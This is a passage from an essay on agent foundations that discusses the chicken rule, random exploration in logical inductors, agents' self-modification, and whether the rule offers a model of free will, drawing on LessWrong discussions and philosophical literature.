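The natural analogue of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may not be enough in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Such an agent can know its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but not exactly, so it can't reliably tell 0 from an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The rule may therefore only force an action's probability to be infinitesimal.

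Dividing by an infinitesimal is possible, but the result depends on how the agent distributes that tiny probability among different possibilities. Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the agent gives taking 10 an infinitesimal probability, and nine-tenths of it belongs to strange possibilities in which taking 10 yields 0. The expected utility of taking 10 is then 1, so the agent takes 5. Similarly, in Fallenstein's problem, the value of an untaken action came from strange cases that the chicken rule did not exclude.

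### Random exploration

Garrabrant describes a similar failure for logical inductors in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market, where simple programs called traders bet on mathematical statements. Traders gain or lose influence depending on how well they bet. An agent can use these prices to estimate the utility of each action and take the one with the highest estimate.

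In the 5-and-10 problem, a single trader that starts with most of the money can make this agent take 5 every time. The trader bets that taking 5 yields 5 and that taking 10 yields 0, so the agent takes 5. The first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take 10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

Garrabrant calls random exploration the counterpart of the chicken rule. The agent takes every action with some small probability, whatever its estimates are, so it sometimes takes 10. When it does, the trader loses its bet and the estimates improve. In the long run, the agent takes 10 in all but a small proportion of rounds.

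Unlike the chicken rule, exploration makes the agent take actions it considers bad. An agent that explores a disastrous option once in every 1,000 decisions will take it about 1,000 times in a million. One reader suggested requiring the market to give every action a minimum probability, without making the agent take it. The reply was that the trader still wouldn't lose any money, because bets on an action are void if the agent doesn't take it, however likely the action seemed. An agent that learns from experience has to take an action sometimes, while for an agent that reasons by proof, it's enough that its formal system can't rule the action out.

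Garrabrant considers it a bigger problem that an exploring agent can take the same action for two different reasons, and that the reason can affect how predictable the action is. Suppose the agent gets 5 for taking 5 or 10 for taking 10, plus 100 times the probability its own market assigned to its taking 5. When the agent explores, that probability is already fixed, so taking 10 always appears to be worth 5 more. The agent therefore learns to take 10 almost every time. The market's probability for 5 becomes small, and the agent gets little more than 10 per round, while an agent that reliably took 5 would get about 105.

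The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't foresee random defections, so the agent gets a better outcome when it makes them, and it learns to defect. The chicken rule doesn't cause this failure in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, because the agent compares conditionals in which the prediction changes with the action. An agent that explores sees only what happens when it departs from the prediction. If the predictor is powerful enough to foresee when the agent will explore, the prediction again changes with the action, and this difficulty disappears.

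According to one reply to Garrabrant, the first obstacle comes from the approximation, since modal agents don't need the chicken rule. According to another, logical inductors can solve this version of the 5-and-10 problem if they obey the rules of propositional logic and give probability 1 to everything already proved. But the example stands for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience, so solving the easy case by proof doesn't help with them.

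In a later discussion, one participant described the chicken rule and exploration as ways of cutting the logical links between an agent's action and anything that predicts it. Links that help an opponent in a guessing game are worth cutting, but others are useful, such as a short argument that lets a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma predict cooperation. The participant suggested that the agent should first choose, predictably, how predictable to be. To do so, the agent would have to know what would follow from each option, which raises the problem of counterfactuals again. Another participant proposed applying the chicken rule to this choice too, but expected some of the same problems to recur.

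### Whether an agent would keep the rule

Benson-Tilsen also asked whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the chicken rule. Deleting it could change the agent's choices, because the formal system could then prove which action the agent takes. The rule might still look like wasted computation, since it never fires if the formal system is sound. The agent would have difficulty proving the rule's benefit, because the obvious proof that a successor with the rule takes the best action relies on the formal system's consistency, which the system can't prove.

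In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents would want to modify themselves. Löb's theorem had caused problems for earlier work on agents that reason by proof, so they consider agents that maximise expected utility. They first prove that the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, if a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it finally produces. For every self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so the two are equally good.

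Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out its whole policy in advance. Their more ambitious theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. The agent knows that the same decision rule will choose its later actions, but doesn't need to know what those actions will be. The theorem requires strong assumptions, including one that they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It also limits each self-modification to changing the response to one observation.

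These theorems don't settle whether an agent would delete the chicken rule. In their formal model, a self-modification changes which action the agent takes after some observation, so removing a clause from the agent's code without changing any of its actions doesn't count as one. The model also assumes that agents can condition on taking each action. This makes sense only if they don't already know what they will do, and the chicken rule guaranteed that Slepnev's agent didn't know.

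Demski and colleagues would like to extend their results to agents with limited computing power, using logical induction, but they say it doesn't yet support a suitable version of UDT. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so an agent that stuck to the policy those beliefs recommend could do very badly. The agent also needs to reason sensibly about what would follow if it took a given action in a given state of belief. They conjecture that further conditions on its beliefs would make this possible. One is that if the agent believes a statement holds for every number, it should believe each instance to a similar degree, even instances too large for it to have considered.

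## 2011 to 2026: the rule as a model of free will

Nesov and Slepnev introduced the chicken rule to stop an agent from misjudging its options. Some people on LessWrong connected it with free will, because an agent that follows the rule can't work out what it will do, even though its code allows only one result. Slepnev hinted at this in December 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which says that comparing actions makes sense in a deterministic universe because the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

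### The argument

No single writer has set out the argument in full, but their remarks support this version:

1. An agent can choose between actions only if its own theory of the world leaves each of them open.
2. The chicken rule ensures this. If S is sound, S refutes none of the agent's actions.
3. The agent's code still determines a single action, and someone with a stronger formal system can prove which one.
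4. S never settles which action the agent takes. The agent settles it by acting.
5. So an agent in a deterministic world can have a real choice.

The mathematical claims hold if S is sound and an oracle is available. It is less clear that choosing requires openness, or that the agent "settles" anything by acting.

The best support for the first premise is that Slepnev's agent can't compare its actions sensibly once S refutes one of them. But that is because it relies on material conditionals. McCarthy's greedy John doesn't rely on them, and can compare two actions even though his theory implies which one he will take. The premise therefore holds for one type of agent, and extending it to everyone who chooses requires a further argument.

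Mullen (2018), in a doctoral thesis in philosophy, describes a related puzzle. An option must be both subjectively and objectively available to the agent, but it is hard to see how anything can be both. For example, two-boxing is available from the agent's point of view because S doesn't rule it out, but the code will never return 2. Mullen solves the puzzle by letting the agent's perspective determine the options and by treating options as decisions. This fits UDT well, since the agent chooses only what its program returns. It also helps with agents who are wrong about their situation, since someone who doesn't know that the door is locked can still decide to leave the room, even though they can't leave it.

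### What "could have done otherwise" means

Many people who think that determinism rules out free will hold that an agent could have done otherwise only if the same past and the same laws allowed a different action. Slepnev's agent, one of the constant programs that *Controlling Constant Programs* discusses, fails this test. Since A takes no input, "A() = 2" is false in every possible history in which a machine runs A correctly. A deterministic person would also fail the test, but different events earlier in life might have led that person to a different choice.

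Other philosophers mean that the agent would have acted differently if its reasons had been different. Slepnev's agent passes this test. If the predictor offers $500 instead of $1,000,000, one-boxing yields $500 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. But Slepnev's 2010 agent, which had no chicken rule, would do the same if its search was long enough.

The rule adds a sense of "could" that is relative to the agent's theory. Before the agent acts, S plus "A() = 2" is consistent, so S cannot rule out that the agent will take both boxes. Once the agent has taken one box and added "A() = 1" to S, the enlarged system proves that the agent does not take both. Saying afterwards that the agent could have taken both boxes must therefore mean that S had not ruled this out before the choice.

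This resembles ordinary ignorance. Someone who hasn't looked at a tossed coin can also say that it could be heads. But that person can find out by looking, whereas the agent could search the proofs of S forever without learning what it will do, and has to act to find out.

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the agent settles anything. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a LessWrong post, argues that Newcomb's problem has only two possible worlds, one with a one-boxer who wins and one with a two-boxer who loses. On this view, deciding is the experience of learning which world you live in. The post admits that this is an uncomfortable picture, in which the person deciding is like a passenger turning a fake steering wheel.

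In another LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem, one participant argued that decisions do settle what happens, and compared the agent to a calculator that prints 83 given 71 + 12. The sum determines the answer, and every working calculator has to match it. In the same way, the participant argued, the agent's algorithm determines the action, and a correct predictor has to match the algorithm. Someone replied that nobody discusses whether a calculator *should* print 83 or 84.

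The reply identifies a real difference, but it doesn't show that the agent only learns its action. Slepnev's agent compares the consequences of its two outputs before returning one, which a calculator doesn't do. The programs also give some basis for saying that the agent settles what is in the second box. U runs A and computes the box's contents from the result, while A reasons about U without running it. The conditionals in S don't show which program runs the other. The claim that the agent settles the contents therefore depends on how the programs are built, which would be the same without the chicken rule.

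### Ignorance or reasons

In December 2011, Nesov wondered whether an agent that made itself incomprehensible to S would formalise free will. He added that it would do so "by an act of then-mysterious free will".

This act leads to a regress. Suppose a choice is free only if the agent is opaque to S. Then the agent's decision to become opaque was free only if the agent was already opaque, in which case it had no need to decide. The chicken rule avoids the regress because a programmer writes it into the agent from the beginning, so the agent owes its openness to someone else's decision.

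A clearer definition of free will came from a 2012 LessWrong exchange about Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which a powerful agent can compute a weak predictor's prediction. A reader suggested that the trouble came from combining free will with advance knowledge of the prediction, because two-boxing is then the only consistent answer. Nesov asked for an explanation without the term "free will". The reader answered that an agent has free will if it can't prove what it will decide before it decides.

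Another participant asked why knowing beforehand that someone will take both boxes should make that person less free, when knowing it afterwards doesn't. The reader replied that other people's knowledge never matters, because free will in this sense is the agent's own ignorance of what it will decide. The definition is therefore compatible with a perfect predictor, and with an outside proof of the action, as long as the agent doesn't have that proof.

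Nesov disagreed that such ignorance is essential. In his view, an agent chooses correctly if its action depends on comparing the consequences of its possible actions. Knowing the action in advance does no harm unless the agent uses this knowledge to construct the decision, for instance by acting to fulfil the prediction. The chicken rule prevents this, which makes it easier to prove that the agent chooses by consequences.

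In Nesov's example, an agent takes the right action for the wrong reason. The agent doesn't use the chicken rule, and its proof system is sound and proves that it will one-box. The reader expected the system also to prove that two-boxing yields 10^10 dollars, which would make the agent two-box and the system inconsistent. Nesov answered that this can't happen with a sound system. The agent would instead find a proof of something that makes it one-box, such as that two-boxing loses $300. It then wins the million and its system has proved nothing false, but its reason for rejecting two-boxing is spurious. By Nesov's standard, the choice is defective even though a better reason would have led to the same action.

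### Independence without deliberation

Any definition of free will based on what S can't prove faces a simple counterexample. The program A*, which showed that opacity doesn't require the chicken rule, only checks whether S is consistent, returning 1 if it is and 2 if it isn't. A sound S can't prove which number A* returns, so both outputs are open in S until someone runs the program. A* has all the openness that the argument requires, but it considers no options and would return 1 whatever the payoffs were, even if 1 stood for taking $5 and 2 for taking $10.

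So openness is not enough for choice. A defender can reply that the argument treats openness only as a requirement, and that the agent must also select its action by comparing consequences. Takács likewise treats the failure of prediction only as a necessary condition.

One might also try to exclude the program because it takes no notice of predictions about itself, whereas Slepnev's agent would contradict any prediction that S proved. This doesn't work, because a program can apply the chicken rule and then return 1 in every universe. It is as ready to defy S as Slepnev's agent, and it deliberates no more than the consistency checker does. The two features can occur separately or together:

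| Program | Can S settle its action? | Does it compare consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns 1 | Yes | No |
| Reports whether S is consistent | No | No |
| Applies the chicken rule, then returns 1 | No | No |
| Slepnev's 2010 agent, with a limit on proof length | Yes | Yes |
| Slepnev's 2011 agent, with an oracle | No | Yes |

The 2010 agent is the hardest case for the argument. S can prove which action the agent takes, but the agent finds no such proof before deciding. If it searches long enough, it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because it has proved that one-boxing yields more. It seems odd to deny that this agent chooses while granting that the 2011 agent does, since both rank the same two actions by the same two conditionals.

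Some people on LessWrong have proposed definitions that handle these cases differently. One commenter said that free will implies that no predictor can be certain of the choice, but declined to claim the converse because it would credit random processes or undecidable algorithms with free will. Another suggested that someone acts freely if every good explanation of the action involves their preference or decision. The consistency checker fails this test because its output can be fully explained using only S and the program's code. Slepnev's 2010 agent passes, even though S can prove what it does.

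McCarthy (2000) thought that agents can have more or less free will, or different kinds of it. On this view, we don't have to decide which program in the table "has" free will. Openness could be a kind of free will, or a feature that makes deliberation work better. The second option is easier to defend, since programs that have openness without deliberation gain nothing from it.

### Open to whom?

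The agent's action is open only relative to S. A stronger system can prove which action the agent takes, so whether the agent has a choice seems to depend on which system one picks. The natural answer is to pick the system in which the agent reasons, much as Spohn locates freedom in the agent's own model of the decision.

For this answer to work, S has to be strong enough to prove what follows from each action but unable to prove which one the agent takes. A system that proves nothing about the agent leaves the agent's choice open, but it also proves nothing about the consequences of each action, and Slepnev's agent gives up if it can't find a utility for every action. Newcomb's problem shows that S can meet both requirements.

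It is harder to justify limiting the agent to S. Someone who trusts S has good reason to believe that S is consistent, and that S stays consistent with its own consistency added as an axiom. In the two-action version of Newcomb's problem, this belief is enough to prove that the agent one-boxes. So the agent remains ignorant of its action only because it doesn't draw a conclusion that its trust in S supports. If its programmer adds the belief to S, the chicken rule applies to the enlarged system, and the agent then needs to trust that system to learn its action. An agent of this design can never use everything it has good reason to believe when it compares its options.

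The LessWrong post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* was an attempt to find a kind of openness that doesn't depend on the observer. In one of its examples, a student must choose between studying for an exam and going to the beach. The student concludes that studying is pointless because, in a deterministic universe, the result has been fixed since the beginning of time. The post is meant to explain why this reasoning is mistaken.

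The post first gives the diagonal argument that an algorithm can't compute its own choice in advance because it could then choose something else. The post acknowledges that this shows only that someone could write an algorithm that contradicts such a prediction. Other algorithms run a subroutine that determines their choice and return its answer.

The second argument uses the halting problem to show that no observer has a general method for finding an algorithm's output. Running a different algorithm that always gives the same output doesn't solve this in general, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every pair of algorithms whether they compute the same function. The post concludes that an algorithm's choice is unknowable in principle from both inside and outside, and that this is what it means that the algorithm "could" have chosen differently.

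Nesov replied that these results are about answering the question for all algorithms at once. Many particular algorithms are easy to understand. For example, a person can tell without doing the additions that a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 will return 5,050, because the sum is 100 × 101 / 2. Nesov added that the algorithm a person runs on may also be one whose behaviour they can discover. He described the chicken rule as a way of making this "unhappen", because an agent that would act contrary to anything it worked out about its own behaviour can never work that behaviour out.

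This is the clearest statement of what the rule adds to undecidability. Under the halting problem, a predictor can still succeed with any particular agent, while the rule guarantees that the agent's own formal system fails to predict that agent. The rule doesn't achieve the post's goal of leaving the agent's choice open for all observers.

The student would be mistaken even if the result were fixed and predictable, because passing may still depend on studying. An observer who knew that the student would study and pass would still say that studying was worthwhile. The rule does prevent a related error, in which an agent goes to the beach because it has proved that it will.

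The post's author published it with a note that they no longer endorsed it or its follow-up. The follow-up equates free will with the fact that nobody can know what a function returns without computing it. Because it counts every way of finding the answer as computing the function, the claim is true by definition. The claim also applies to a light switch, and the author accepted that a light switch has as much free will as a person. One commenter objected that before someone runs an algorithm, its output is unknown but already determined. The same objection applies to reading the independence of "A() = 1" from S as a gap in determinism.

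### Knowing the action and still choosing

An agent can follow the chicken rule and still know what it will do. Suppose a programmer gives Slepnev's agent a second formal system, T, strong enough to prove that the agent one-boxes. The agent still applies the chicken rule to S and compares its actions in S. It also reads what T proves, but its code never uses it. The agent knows that it will take one box, and it does so because one-boxing has the higher value in S.

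This agent lacks free will by the reader's definition, since it has proved its decision in advance, but its choice is faultless by Nesov's standard. Deleting T seems to gain the agent nothing, since the comparison that produces its action would be the same. The agent resembles Hieronymi's prospective parent, who trusts a friend's prediction that they will adopt a child but still has to decide, based on reasons, whether to adopt. Both cases count against the idea that choosing requires ignorance. A defender of the argument could say instead that the agent needs openness only in the theory it uses to compare its actions, but this makes openness a technical condition on one part of the agent's reasoning.

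The reader in the 2012 exchange also disliked the required ignorance, calling it a serious limitation, and tried to design an agent without it. In outline, the agent works like this:

```
1. Find the calls in U that S proves equal to A().
2. For each action p, work out what U returns
   when each of these calls returns p.
3. Return the p with the highest result.
```

In Newcomb's problem, both calls return the same value as A. Replacing them with 1 gives 1,000,000, and replacing them with 2 gives 1,000, so the agent one-boxes. A proof that it will one-box doesn't change its choice, because the agent compares the results of the replacements instead of relying on conditionals that the proof would make vacuous.

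Slepnev asked what would happen if someone disguised U so that it contained no recognisable calls. He also said that the design seemed equivalent to an earlier idea of his, in which the agent looks for any function F such that S proves U() = F(A()), then returns the action that maximises F. But many functions satisfy this equation. If the agent first finds the function that always equals 1,000, its choice seems to make no difference. It may then take both boxes, which makes the equation true. The agent can safely know its action only if it can reliably find out what its actions lead to, which was the original problem.

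An agent can also learn its own action from evidence. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the same reader asked about Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who accurately predicts people will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller seems able to prove that they will pay.

Suppose a traveller who follows the chicken rule adds two statements to S: that they are in town, and that the driver rescues only people who pay. S now proves that the traveller pays, so the traveller refuses, and one of the two statements is false. An updateless traveller avoids this by comparing policies without first adding to S that they are in town. They pay because that policy leads to rescue, while refusing would leave them in the desert. This protects the traveller's choice, but the traveller has to deliberate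 as though they didn't know where they were. Most people in the traveller's position would know that they were in town, expect to pay, and see no conflict with deciding to do so.

### People, and openness without the rule

People don't reason in a sound formal system. They hold contradictory beliefs and overlook most of what their beliefs imply. They also have no chicken rule, and seldom do something just because they have concluded that they won't.

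Showing a person a proof of what they will do need not have any particular effect. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* treats a person as a function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, …) that takes inputs and returns an action. Here *a* is a supposed proof that the person will do A, and the other inputs are everything else that affects them. The person may do A for some values of *b* and *c* and not for others. If they read the proof and don't do A, the proof was wrong. A correct proof has to account for the fact that the person reads it. According to the post, there are probably not many cases where presenting a proof is enough to ensure the action.

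Some people defy predictions about their behaviour, but more often people ignore them. One LessWrong commenter suggested that people treat such predictions as attempts to manipulate them, unless they consider the speaker knowledgeable and trustworthy. Someone who ignores a prediction can go on deliberating without contradicting it. The chicken rule is a cruder defence, since it makes the agent do the opposite of what was predicted, whatever the consequences.

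Also, real machines can use only the finite form of the rule, which postpones the proof of the action until after the agent has acted. For people and computers, then, the argument would at best support the idea that freedom comes from limited time rather than from incompleteness.

Another LessWrong comment describes an attempt to get incompleteness back without the rule or an oracle. The agent searches for proofs in PA in a random order, set by a number called a seed. The statement "I take action A" means that the agent takes A whatever the seed is. If PA were inconsistent, different seeds might lead to different proofs and so to different actions. PA can't prove that it is consistent, so it can't prove that every search gives the same result, though PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" can prove this.

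The comment presents this as a middle path between determinism and chance. People often object that randomness doesn't help with free will, because a random action is arbitrary. In this proposal, PA doesn't determine the action, but the stronger system does, so the action isn't arbitrary.

The comment gives no proof, and the idea works only if there are infinitely many seeds. With 64-bit seeds, for example, there are only 2^64 possibilities, so if the search halts for each one, PA can prove every result and then prove that they all agree. With infinitely many seeds, PA may be able to prove the result for each seed but not that it holds for all of them. But any actual agent uses a single seed, and PA can prove what it does with that seed. The agent's action is therefore open only in a description that leaves out the seed. The comment acknowledges this and attributes something like free will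 to leaving such "microscopic" details unspecified.

One advantage of the proposal over earlier attempts to use randomness is that copies of the agent don't need the same seed. When a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested giving the agent a small probability of acting at random, Slepnev objected that copies of the agent would have to share their randomness, which is unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the new proposal, "I cooperate" covers every seed, including a copy's, so PA can prove that if the statement is true, the copy cooperates. This leaves out the possibility that some seeds lead to cooperation and others to defection.

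*The Ammann Hypothesis* looks for the source of openness in the brain's attempts to predict itself. The post credits the idea to Nora Ammann and notes that Steven Byrnes has expressed similar ideas. The argument starts from the observation that a simple process can be hard to predict for someone who sees only part of it. For example, a hare can dodge with little thought, but a fox needs a bigger brain to anticipate it.

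The post's example is a process with two hidden states, A and B, that prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. It prints 1 only when it moves from B to A, and 0 when it stays in either state or moves from A to B. Suppose that it stays or moves with equal probability. After a 1, an observer knows that the process is in state A. After *n* further zeros, the probability that it is in state B is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the probability that it prints 1 next is half of that:

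| Zeros since the last 1 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/8 |

Each additional zero changes the forecast slightly. A perfect predictor of the same general type therefore needs infinitely many states, although the process itself has two. The post proposes that a brain faces the same kind of gap when it predicts its own actions. It would find uncertainty in them that it can't remove, experience this as a mysterious force that chooses, and perhaps call it "free will".

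One commenter thought the example exaggerated the gap, because a predictor of another type only has to count the zeros since the last 1, and about 500 bits would be enough for any practical count. The author answered that the example stays within one type of model, and that a gap remains even if it isn't infinite.

A more serious problem is that the gap doesn't cause the uncertainty, which comes from the hidden state and the random moves. Even a predictor with infinitely many states, which makes the best possible forecasts, gives a probability of 1/4 after one zero. The gap only concerns how much memory the predictor needs to calculate the right probability. The hypothesis also covers too much, because people are bad at predicting their hiccups but don't experience them as choices. Its advantage over the chicken rule is that it doesn't require people to defy predictions, and it may help explain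 why their actions seem open to them.

### Control and responsibility

Doyle divides the main arguments that determinism rules out free will into two types. One type claims that under determinism people would not be the source of their actions in the right way, and the other that they could not do otherwise. The chicken rule is relevant only to the ability to do otherwise, and only in the sense of what S leaves open.

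The chicken rule doesn't help us decide whether an agent is the source of its actions. A programmer chose the agent's code, its formal system S and the order in which it checks its actions. If the programmer writes an agent that takes bribes whenever they pay well, S can't prove in advance that the agent will take one, but this doesn't help us decide whether to blame the agent or the programmer.

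The usual compatibilist answer to worries about whether an agent is the source of its decisions doesn't need incompleteness. *Thou Art Physics*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a person is part of physics, so their decisions are one of the ways in which physics determines the future. It rejects the picture in which "Me" and "Physics" are separate causes competing to determine the future, so that if physics determines everything, there is nothing left for me to do. The same answer applies to an agent whose formal system can prove what it will do.

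Control also requires more than open options. In Fallenstein's problem, S leaves both actions open, but the agent assigns the better one a value of 0 and gets 5 when it could have had 10. A person who chose under a similar false belief might be excused because of that belief. It would hardly count against them that their own theory didn't rule out the better action.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson recalls the trial of Leopold and Loeb, two young men who had kidnapped and killed a 14-year-old boy. Their lawyer, Clarence Darrow, argued that the universe is deterministic and asked who could say what genetic or environmental influences had caused the crime. They were sentenced to life imprisonment instead of death, though apparently because of their age and not this argument. *Decisions are not about changing the world* quotes a reply to this kind of defence from Ambrose Bierce. A philosopher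 says that hanging is unjust because there is no free will, and an officer agrees that there is none and answers, "We hang because we must."

It would not have helped the prosecution to prove that the killers couldn't have known beforehand what they would do. Courts often treat a planned killing as worse than an impulsive one, and someone who has planned a murder may be quite certain of going through with it. If freedom required not knowing what one will decide, the planner would be less free than someone who killed on impulse, and for that reason less to blame.
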